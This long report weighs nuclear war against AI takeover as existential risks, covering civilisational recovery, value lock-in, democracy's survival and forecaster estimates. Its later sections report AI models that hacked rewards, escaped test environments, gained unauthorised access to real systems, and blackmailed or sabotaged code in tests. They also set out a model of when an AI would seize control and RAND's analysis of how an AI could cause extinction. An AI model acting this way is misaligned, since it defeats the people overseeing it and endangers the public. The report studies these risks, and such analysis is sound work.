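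A friction of 16 still seems too high for a single collapse. It would mean that people who still had our books needed as long to get from the atomic bomb to the stars as has passed since the emperor Trajan. A friction of 4 is harder to dismiss, and it would make a collapse roughly a third to three-quarters as bad as extinction. That is well above the 15 percent at which war overtook AI in the invented example.

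Michael Dickens, a commenter on the essay, pointed out a mismatch between its apple tree parable and its equation. The parable illustrates how hard it is to rebuild, while the equation shows that a higher annual risk means more setbacks before anyone reaches the stars. Arepo agreed that the parable fitted badly. Dickens still thought the general argument was good, but he remained more confident than Arepo that extinction matters most.

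The model also depends on what counts as success. If a few hundred million good years on Earth would be enough, civilisation needs to become safe, which might happen long before it becomes interstellar. Arepo concedes that the argument is irrelevant if advanced AI arrives within about a decade and either kills everyone or solves all the other problems.

### A population that never catches up

Parfit's argument that extinction is uniquely bad assumes that numbers recover as well as technology. The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, tested that assumption against standard models of how many children people have. They use a simple measure:

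long-term value ratio = percentage of present and future lives lost ÷ percentage of present lives lost

For extinction, this ratio is 100 percent divided by 100 percent, or 1. If the population always recovers, the ratio for any smaller catastrophe is less than 1, and close to zero if humanity has a long future afterwards.

Suppose a plague kills half of humanity but leaves farms and factories untouched, so each survivor has twice as much land and machinery. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so the richer survivors have more children until the population returns to its old limit. But if social norms determine family size, people keep having as many children as before, and the population stays at half of what it would have been.

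In the third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, higher wages have two opposite effects. They make children more affordable, but parents also lose more pay when they take time off work to raise them. Using standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden find that the second effect is larger when the initial loss is greater than about 13 percent. The population then ends up proportionally smaller than it was just after the disaster. They warn against reading much into the exact figures.

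War differs from plague because it destroys factories as well as people. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much to work with as before. Wages don't change, so in these models people have as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population is permanently half what it would have been. The ratio of permanent to initial population loss is 1, the same as for extinction. Malthus's model still predicts a recovery if the land is unharmed, but not if the war ruins natural resources in the same proportion, as Alexandrie notes in a later summary.

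This would reverse Parfit's comparison of the two wars. If a war that kills 99 percent of people also removes 99 percent of all future lives, killing everyone else removes only the remaining 1 percent. The gap between peace and the first war would then be 99 times the gap between the two wars, even for someone who cares equally about every generation.

The result is a good reason not to assume that the population would recover, but it is weaker as a prediction. Economists built the Barro–Becker model to explain modern families with wages, careers and a choice about children, and Alexandrie and Eden doubt that it will hold indefinitely. A collapse deep enough to end industry would probably bring back conditions more like those Malthus described, with most people farming and little contraception. If 80 million survivors grew by 1 percent a year, the population would reach 8 billion again in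 about 460 years. The population might therefore be more likely to recover after a complete collapse than after a war that left half the world living in modern cities.

Over millions of years, other limits may matter more than family size. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate by Ord that each year of delay in settling space puts 0.00000002 percent of the reachable universe permanently out of range. If the number of future people depends on how much of the universe humanity can reach, a thousand-year setback would reduce that number by only one part in five million, provided the survivors eventually settle space.

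### How long would survivors stay vulnerable?

A weakened civilisation could also suffer a second catastrophe before it recovered from the first. Clare once argued that this danger was small, because large catastrophes are rare and the vulnerable period would last around a hundred years rather than thousands. If the chance of a second catastrophe were 0.1 percent a year, the total risk would be about 10 percent over a century but 63 percent over a thousand years. Clare based the shorter period partly on the recoveries in Europe and Vietnam. Clare also noted that New Zealand alone has five million people, and that survivors in several separate places would give humanity several chances to restart growth.

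A critic in the same online discussion answered that a hundred years offers little comfort if this century is unusually important. A traumatised and divided world might have to make decisions about powerful new technologies, and would handle them worse. The critic expected technological progress to resume eventually, but worried that political and moral progress might not. Clare conceded that the original argument had an unstated assumption that history's most important decisions would come only after civilisation had recovered.

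Whether a war would delay the dangers from advanced AI and engineered pathogens depends on how much it destroys. Nobody could develop either without electricity, so a complete collapse would postpone both dangers, perhaps for centuries. A war that wrecked Europe, Russia and North America but left chip factories and laboratories running elsewhere would not delay them. The surviving powers could still build the most dangerous technologies, and after such a war they would have little reason to trust one another.

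## Would a rebuilt world be worse governed?

A war could destroy much of the future's value even if people rebuilt every power station and laboratory afterwards, if it changed who held power and what they valued. This version of the war argument doesn't depend on extinction or a failed recovery. Nick Beckstead set it out in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), and William MacAskill returned to it ten years later.

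Beckstead notes that catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people are much more likely than ones that kill everybody, with advanced AI as a possible exception. If a war that kills hundreds of millions is a thousand times more likely than one that kills everyone, it is the larger risk provided it destroys more than a thousandth of the future's value. Beckstead guesses that a full recovery is much more likely than not, but sees little basis for confidence. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 percent of the world's people, and neither world war seems to have killed more than about 4 percent. Beckstead compares our position to that of someone looking after a sapling who knows little about trees and has to guess whether it will still become a great redwood after losing 40 percent of its branches.

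### How a bad government could last forever

Bad government after a war could make a difference in the long run, even though every terrible government so far has ended or changed. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives two reasons why this pattern might not continue. First, a ruler with AGI could order it to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, who die and change their minds, an AI can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and check its goals against the original version. Second, the distances between stars may make a settled star system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker, so the first division of territory in space could be permanent.

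A dictator wouldn't need these technologies at the start. MacAskill and Assadi imagine one who secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and has AGI before the twenty years are over.

How long good government has to return therefore depends on whether the war leaves anyone able to build advanced AI soon afterwards.

### Would the war destroy the democracies?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, worries that a catastrophe could destroy existing democracies. Beckstead worries that a catastrophe that hit certain regions especially hard could leave open societies much weaker relative to authoritarian ones, and that an authoritarian state might end up with as much influence as the United States had in 2015.

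OscarD (2026) argues in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* that democracies would probably survive better than other countries. The essay, written in September 2025, describes a scenario in which a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a war, and a severe nuclear winter reduces the world's population to less than a billion. The United States and the European Union would suffer terribly, but so would Russia, China, and much of Africa and the Middle East. The least affected places would probably be unusually democratic ones: Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and perhaps South Africa. They are far from the likely targets, the ocean keeps them warmer, and many of them grow more food than they eat.

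OscarD got this list partly by asking language models, which is not strong evidence. But the essay also cites a study that ranks Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient island nations, and the crop simulations by Xia and colleagues support the choice of Australia.

The argument is convincing for a war that causes a severe nuclear winter, but much less convincing for a war between NATO and Russia without one. China would still have its harvests, its factories and well over a billion people, while Australia and New Zealand together have little more than 30 million. Democracy would survive in several countries, but they would have little influence over what happened next, so the world could end up worse governed than after a war that killed more people.

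### Is today's democracy a lucky accident?

MacAskill also thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again. If he is right, people rebuilding from nothing would probably end up with less democracy than we have.

The world is more democratic than it was for most of history, but it is becoming less so. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of people live in the autocracies, and only 7 percent live in liberal democracies, which have strong checks on the government as well as free elections. For the average person, democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level, and the United States no longer counts as a liberal democracy. This suggests MacAskill is right that democracy is fragile. It also means that a war would destroy less democracy than when Beckstead wrote,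 and that the world could reach advanced AI under mostly authoritarian governments even without a war.

To find out how often democracy arises independently, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each one was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it. OscarD then quickly checked the borderline cases. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois, and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. OscarD concludes that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

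If each society has a 4 in 74 chance of becoming somewhat democratic, the chance that at least one of 36 does is 1 − (70/74)^36, or about 86 percent. However, OscarD calls the 4-in-74 count weak evidence, because it is hard to judge how democratic an ancient society was or whether it copied its neighbours. OscarD also thinks democracy might have appeared around the time of industrialisation even without Athens, in which case we could learn little from ancient history.

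A bigger problem is that one democracy among 36 societies isn't enough, because the outcome depends on which society industrialises first and comes to dominate the others. OscarD answers that democratic and inclusive institutions help economies grow in the long run, so that society is likely to be a democracy. But if only 4 societies in 74 are democratic, democracies would have an even chance only if each were more than 17 times as likely to get ahead as each non-democracy. Britain had a parliament when it industrialised, but only a small minority of its people could vote.

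OscarD's argument about memory is much stronger. If recovery takes decades or a few centuries, people in places like Australia will remember that they used to elect their governments, and many will want to do so again. They would therefore start from a different position than the 74 civilisations on the list, though that memory might be lost if recovery takes several thousand years.

Even a strong memory of democracy might not restore it in time. In a reply to the essay, the commenter Denkenberger pointed out that a damaged world might be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian regime that then became permanent. Values that worsened only temporarily could also shape AGI, which could lock them in. This seems to be the most serious objection to OscarD's optimism, because a democratic revival fifty years after a war would come too late if somebody had settled the important questions in the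 first twenty.

### Would survivors trust each other less?

MacAskill expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open to new moral ideas. OscarD expects their values to be about as good as ours. Ruthless people might do best at first by looting, but within a few years cooperative communities would probably be the ones that still had food. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing literature review on collapse, offers some historical support for this, reporting that societies with more popular participation tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions.

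People can cooperate with their neighbours without being impartial, though. A village that shares its grain fairly but shoots strangers at the gate is cooperative, and might survive very well. If survivors learn that kind of cooperation, MacAskill could be right about how they would treat outsiders even if OscarD is right about how they would treat each other.

People sometimes cite the Black Death as a reason for optimism. A reader of Beckstead's article pointed out that it left the surviving peasants of western Europe with plentiful land and high wages, and that feudalism never recovered. Beckstead replied that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it can't show whether a similar disaster would interrupt that progress now. Nuclear war, unlike plague, also destroys factories, so its survivors might not gain the same bargaining power.

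A catastrophe might teach people to be more careful. MacAskill thinks this effect is real but small, since the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. OscarD agrees and adds that a war could make countries more suspicious of each other.

*Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (Aldred, 2022) asked people to imagine 100 worlds in which a collapse kills 90 percent of people and technology later recovers completely. They estimated in how many of those worlds humanity would end up with worse, similar or better values in the long run. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows how the average value of the future would change if worse values made it 10 percent less valuable and better values made it 10 percent more valuable.

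| Who guessed | Worse | Similar | Better | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 | −2% |
| Jack_S | 45 | – | 55 | +1% |
| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 | −6.8% |

These are guesses by four people online, and Guthmann admitted to having almost no idea. They disagree mostly about whether we were lucky to end up with our present values. Jack_S thought the past few centuries could easily have gone worse if, for example, the Nazi or Soviet empire had come to dominate. Another commenter, David Manheim, saw no reason to think that our history had gone better than average, and suspected that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99 percent of people died.

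The evidence is far too thin to conclude that a collapse might be good for the long-term future despite billions of deaths. But anyone who agrees with Jack_S's numbers has to deal with that awkward conclusion, because the numbers imply that a collapse would probably improve humanity's values. The reading group also noticed this.

### One country left to shape advanced AI

In his reply to Vasco Grilo, described earlier, Carl Shulman makes a more specific argument that doesn't depend on how a new civilisation would develop its values. If a war largely destroyed the economies of NATO and Russia, along with NATO's semiconductor supply chains, China would dominate the world just as people were about to build AGI. Shulman thinks this would make a big difference to the chance of permanent totalitarianism, in which one dictator's values override everyone else's, and that the resulting loss would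 be very large compared with the direct extinction risk.

This result doesn't require extreme assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war that ruins NATO and Russia but spares China has a 2 percent chance of happening this century, that it would make permanent dictatorship 5 percentage points more likely, and that the dictatorship would destroy half of the future's value. The expected loss is 0.05 percent of the future's value, or 1 part in 2,000. The more defensible estimates of direct extinction risk from nuclear winter were between 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 18,000 per century, so the expected loss from dictatorship would be roughly 9 to 90 times larger.

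Shulman's argument works better without a severe nuclear winter, because a severe winter would ruin China's harvests too. But it depends on China staying out of the war, and Grilo suggested that the United States might attack China rather than give up its position as the leading power.

Grilo also rightly noted that there is little research on how likely lock-in is, or on how much it matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship develops powerful AI. Shulman agreed that journals had published little on AI development in dictatorships. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to AI lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. This seems far too low. Grilo's own figures imply about a 5 percent chance per century of a nuclear war that leaves too little food for everyone. Even if only wars that large could lead to lock-in, fewer than one in five million of them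 would have to lead to it for the chance to be below 1 in 100 million.

Grilo's better argument is that people who fear lock-in should work on it directly, for example by influencing how companies and governments develop AI, studying how permanent totalitarianism might arise, or looking for ways to make China more democratic. Grilo guesses that most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism doesn't involve a major catastrophe, and thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best ways to limit the immediate damage from nuclear war were also the best ways to prevent lock-in. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* made much the same argument earlier, that promoting compromise over AGI is more useful than preventing other catastrophes.

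In practice, Shulman mostly agrees. He has favoured giving nuclear risk less than 1 percent of the extra support he would give AI, so the two disagree much more about the size of the danger than about what to do. But the danger of war still matters to people who work directly on AI, because ten years spent improving American AI policy will have achieved very little if a war leaves the decisions to Beijing.

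### Counting futures that are worse but not ruined

Most of the outcomes in these arguments fall short of an existential catastrophe, so a person who looked only at existential risk would miss them. To count such losses as well, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts, and the same formula works for a war:

change in the future's expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

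*P* is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 means without the war, and 1 means with it. Suppose that a war lowers *P* from 90 to 89 percent and *K* from 100 to 95. The first part of the formula is a loss of 1, and the second is a loss of 4.45. More than four-fifths of the long-term damage would then come from making the future worse, and the rest from making an existential catastrophe more likely.

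MacAskill and Assadi propose that people also work on "grand challenges", where decisions can change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. If the war in this example had a 2 percent chance of happening, preventing it would raise the future's expected value by about 0.12 percent, slightly above that threshold.

The second part of the formula disappears if every civilisation that survives and recovers ends up about equally good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested something similar, that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid learning it. Groups with different values might also divide space between them. If a war reduced the share that went to societies with good values from 60 to 40 percent, and the others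 produced nothing of value, the future would lose a third of its worth. By Greaves's definition, with a threshold of 50 percent, that loss would not be an existential catastrophe.

The same reasoning makes the risk from AI more serious, because people could keep control of AI systems and still use them to set up unjust institutions that last forever.

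## What is the case that advanced AI is the larger risk?

A nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors, and they would probably rebuild. People who think AI is the larger risk believe that a takeover might leave no survivors, or survivors with no chance of rebuilding. Their argument has four steps:

1. People build AI systems that are more capable than they are.
2. Nobody can reliably give such a system the right goals, or check which goals it has.
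3. A capable system with the wrong goals has reason to gain power and resist correction.
4. People lose control and never regain it.

In 2023 Macias read an FAQ by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to make this case, and was surprised at how little technical detail it contained. Macias summed up the case as "we are building alien squids and they will eat us all". The worry has since become more respectable. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems among the risks. There are still serious objections to every step of the argument.

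### Will people build something more capable than themselves?

*AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, September 2026) quotes Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying that "we are very far away" from such dangers. If he had to choose, Etzioni would worry about a virus escaping from a lab and killing millions rather than an AI doing the same.

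Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then warned that superintelligence was arriving. Wang expects coming models to automate AI research and improve themselves, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If that happens, what was described as "very far away" could come quite soon.

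Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a better objection than Etzioni's in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify, such as proving a theorem, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

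This matters because taking over the world would be an extremely open-ended task, long and messy, with human opponents and no proof checker to confirm that each move was correct. Progress in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about takeover than it first appears. But Kapoor and colleagues don't claim to have found a permanent limit. They describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests on better models.

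Narayanan and Kapoor went further in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They may be right, but the argument that advanced AI is dangerous doesn't depend on that concept. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, pointed out in September that a system could be dangerous without surpassing people in every field. An AI that was far better than anyone at hacking, persuasion and making money would be a serious problem even if it were bad at other tasks.

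Some critics have compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply that a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. The reply is a good answer to people who say it is too early to work on the problem, but it doesn't help much in judging how likely the problem is.

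### Can anyone set or check an AI's goals?

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding good behaviour rather than writing goals into it directly, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Suppose a company rewards a coding system whenever its programs pass a set of tests. The system might learn to aim for programs that work, or it might learn to make the tests pass by any available means. Nobody would notice the difference until the system found a way to tamper with the tests.

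Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes a similar result from an Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. In later tests of its hacking ability, the model broke out of a simulated closed environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish its task. In other Anthropic tests, leading models have engaged in simulated blackmail, secretly changed code and assisted fraud. The researchers designed these tests to see whether bad behaviour could occur, so the results don't measure how often it would occur in normal use.

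Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" do so. Testing may also become less informative as systems improve, since a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah is more optimistic because he expects AI systems to have small failures before any that could cause extinction, and expects people to learn from the small ones. He therefore put the chance of things going well by default at 90 percent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how a future system might fail.

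In 2026, Anthropic froze and overhauled part of its training infrastructure after discovering that it was struggling to check so many new test environments, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. This is the kind of learning Shah predicted, though it happened because safety checks had fallen behind. Developers can only learn from the failures they notice, which is a problem if the most important failure to catch is a system hiding its goals.

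### Why would a system with the wrong goals want power?

Macias objected that AI systems learn to work with symbols, and that nobody has trained them to hunt people or even to preserve themselves.

The usual argument is that an advanced AI might seek power even if nobody designed it to. Most long-term goals are easier to achieve with more money and computers, and nearly all are harder to achieve after being switched off. A system that was good at planning might therefore seek power and avoid shutdown as a means to some other goal.

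A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose that a system can achieve a share *c* of its goal by obeying its developers. If it tries to take control instead, it achieves the whole goal with probability *s* and nothing otherwise. Then:

taking control is the better choice for the system when *s* > *c*

If *c* is 30 percent and *s* is 1 percent, the system does better by obeying. If it becomes more capable and *s* rises to 50 percent, it does better by trying to take control, even though its goal has not changed. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

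The model also shows how the argument could fail. A system that only aims to translate the document in front of it can achieve almost all of its goal by obeying, so *c* is close to 100 percent and taking control is pointless. If future systems are like this, the third step is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar, with AI remaining a tool that people control. However, companies want agents that can pursue a business objective for months without help, so they have a commercial reason to build systems with longer-term goals.

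Systems with short-term goals have also exceeded their limits. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were only trying to do well on an evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments run by other companies and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' normal cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and mistakes in setting up the environments contributed to the incidents. Eastern Eye reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet during security testing.

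The models in these reports seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks in places where they had no permission to be. None of the reports describes a model with a long-term plan to gain power. This behavior is far from a takeover, but it shows that today's systems will sometimes break through a barrier when doing so helps them finish a task.

### Would people lose control for good?

When an AI system misbehaves today, its developer can shut it down. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that to do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

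The July incidents suggest that progress on access is well under way. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) notes that "critical" is the most dangerous rating in the company's safety framework. The evidence on long-term planning is much weaker.

People might also lose control without anyone fighting over it. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a study of how people might adapt to AI, argues that humanity could lose its power quickly or gradually. In a gradual version, governments and companies hand over one decision after another because AI decides faster and better. Eventually, people could still switch the AI off, but doing so would also shut down the banks, the hospitals and the power grid.

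Kapoor and colleagues have a strong reply to the gradual version. They think how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. An AI might design a new drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials still take years. A slow handover would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

This is less reassuring if an AI acts without permission. Regulations can delay a hospital's purchase of an AI system by years, but they don't slow a system that has broken into the hospital's computers.

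### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. It then examined three methods an AI might use.

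Even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, as the earlier evidence on nuclear war also suggests. Pathogens could plausibly cause human extinction, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but deliberately producing much more powerful greenhouse gases on a large scale could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

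Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction, and that this could not happen by accident. The AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without humans. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger.

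The study is useful because it requires a specific account of how the killing would happen, which discussions of AI risk often leave vague. But it covers only extinction, and an AI could take over without killing everyone. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.013 percent of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. German troops had already overrun much of the country, so the bombing was only part of the reason. Still, conquerors usually need only to destroy a population's ability to resist, which takes far fewer deaths than killing everyone.

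If an AI had permanent control, whether it aimed at extinction would also seem to matter less. It could let humanity die out over centuries as a side effect of using the land and energy for something else, much as people have driven many species extinct without meaning to. It could also leave people alive but powerless, which would still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

### Three differences from war

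Those who consider AI the larger risk argue that if an AI turned against people, that would be worse than a nuclear war in three ways.

The first is that an AI, unlike soot, can adapt to what survivors do, for example by looking for people who have found a way to grow food. In the earlier example of 80 isolated groups, each with a 90 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them died out was about 1 in 4,600. An AI that hunted down the remaining groups and learned from each attempt might raise each group's chance of dying out to 99.9 percent, which would make the chance that nobody survives about 92 percent.

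Armies also adapt, but neither side in a war between NATO and Russia would have any reason to search the highlands of New Guinea for survivors.

An AI that caused a catastrophe would also still be there afterwards. Survivors of a nuclear winter could start to rebuild once the soot had fallen, but anyone who tried to rebuild an independent civilisation after a takeover would face an AI that had already beaten a much stronger civilisation. The share of the future's value lost would therefore be close to 100 percent, unless the AI itself produced something valuable.

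To kill everyone, an AI would have to be able to keep running without people. Today's systems depend on workers who run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. An AI that killed those workers too early would soon stop running, and any survivors could rebuild without interference from it. A competent AI would presumably wait until robots could do the work, or keep people alive to do it. The need for human workers therefore makes early extinction less likely, but it does little to help people regain control.

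The last difference is in the incentives for restraint. Fear of retaliation gives governments a reason not to start a nuclear war, and if one begins, each has an obvious interest in stopping before everyone is dead. Broad and Metz observe that deterrence also helps to explain why states have not attacked each other with anthrax. In AI development, each step forward brings more profit or military power, and nobody knows which step would lead to catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, expects governments not to restrain their own AI companies, because governments see those companies as a source of national power.

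This seems to be the least secure of the three differences. An AI takeover would ruin the winner of the race along with everyone else, so a government convinced of the danger would have as much reason to stop as one facing nuclear retaliation. Many leaders are not convinced, and there is no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade them. But leaders can change their minds, and the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that several AI executives have endorsed slowing down for safety reasons.

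### How seriously to take Hubinger's 10 percent

In his September post, Hubinger also put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He later added that the risk from current models is low; he expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet.

Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent in a decade is about 1 percent a year, the same as Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, but Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure of 0.1 percent in a decade would be about 18 times the higher end of the more defensible range for extinction through nuclear winter, which is 1 in 18,000 over a century.

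This is only one person's judgement, though, and Broad and Metz found several people who distrust where such judgements come from. Zack Korman, a founder of the AI security company Embroidery, was at Oxford when the effective altruism movement there was developing its ideas about AI risk. Korman thinks too many people now "interpret all events in light of this story". Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, says the framing of the debate dates from before deep learning took off and hasn't changed since. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit.

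These are decent reasons not to defer to Hubinger's number, but they don't identify a mistake in the argument, which could be right even if the story is old. Some AI companies may benefit from making their products sound powerful, but it is hard to see how Anthropic benefits when its head of alignment science says the company has no plan to stop its products from killing everyone.

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". This could equally mean that people worry too much about AI or, as Hellman and Cerf have been saying, that they worry too little about nuclear weapons.

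Someone who rejects the takeover argument can still think that people might use AI to cause extinction. A study in *The Lancet* listed malicious use of AI and nuclear war as possible but unlikely causes of extinction this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). An attack using AI could happen even if the AI did exactly what its user wanted.

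### Five conditions for disaster

One sceptic in an online forum debate about war and AI argued that an AI catastrophe is impossible unless five conditions all hold, and did not believe any of them. Some of those conditions look much more plausible now.

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People build models capable of being hostile | Holds: models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests |
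| A hostile model could run on stolen computers | Partly shown: models have broken into outside systems, but running there undetected would be much harder |
| People's countermeasures fail, or people choose to host the model and trade with it | Not shown: developers can still shut their systems down |
| The hostile model is many times more intelligent than safer ones | Not shown |
| Extra intelligence stays useful at very high levels | Holds so far in mathematics, unknown in a conflict |

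It seems physically possible for an AI to run on stolen computers, though the sceptic suggested it might not be. Many organisations already run powerful models on their own hardware, and a stolen computer works as well as a purchased one. The practical difficulty is getting enough advanced chips without anybody noticing.

The fourth condition may not be necessary. Safer models would protect people only if they were already in use, had access to the right systems and were actually safe. If companies trained all their models in similar ways, the models might share a flaw.

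Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject this kind of argument altogether, arguing that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it advances. But harm from today's AI doesn't show that a takeover is likely, and the sceptic is right that a long chain of conditions lowers the probability. The list also omits the condition that the model actually becomes hostile, which a model capable of hostility might never do.

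With that addition there are six conditions, and the chance of a takeover is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. If each has a 50 percent chance this century, the chance of a takeover is about 1.6 percent, but at 20 percent each it falls to about 0.006 percent, or roughly 1 in 16,000.

Grilo's figures imply about a 5 percent chance per century of a nuclear war that leaves too little food to feed everyone. MacAskill's estimate implies a chance of up to 5 percent that civilisation would never recover from a collapse. If every such war caused a collapse, the risk of a permanent collapse would be at most 0.25 percent per century, not counting the danger of a worse-governed world. AI is the larger risk by this measure if the six conditions have an average probability of more than about 37 percent.

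If the conditions about capable models, stolen computers and useful intelligence now each have a 90 percent probability, the other three would have to average less than about 15 percent for war to be the larger risk. Someone who ranks war first on these figures has to be fairly confident that advanced AI won't turn against people, that people could contain it if it did, or that safer systems could counter it.

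## What do forecasters and experts say when asked about both risks?

One can ask people how likely each danger is to end in disaster instead of multiplying guessed probabilities together. Three well-known sets of estimates cover both AI and nuclear war. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, Toby Ord published personal estimates in 2020, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The institute's posts on its AI and nuclear forecasts list the older estimates beside its own.

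| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | AI | Nuclear war | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.5 |
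| Experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |

All the forecasters and experts asked about both risks consider AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction or existential catastrophe, but superforecasters consider nuclear war more likely to cause mass death.

### The 2008 survey and Ord's estimates

The median respondent in 2008 gave superintelligent AI a 5 percent chance of killing at least a billion people by 2100, and the same chance of killing everyone. For nuclear war, the figures were 10 percent and 1 percent. Respondents therefore thought nuclear war was twice as likely to kill a billion people, but that an AI able to kill that many would probably kill everyone. They put the chance of extinction from wars of every kind at 4 percent, close to the figure for AI. The fivefold gap in the table is therefore only between AI and nuclear war,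 and the same survey gives some support to concern about war in general.

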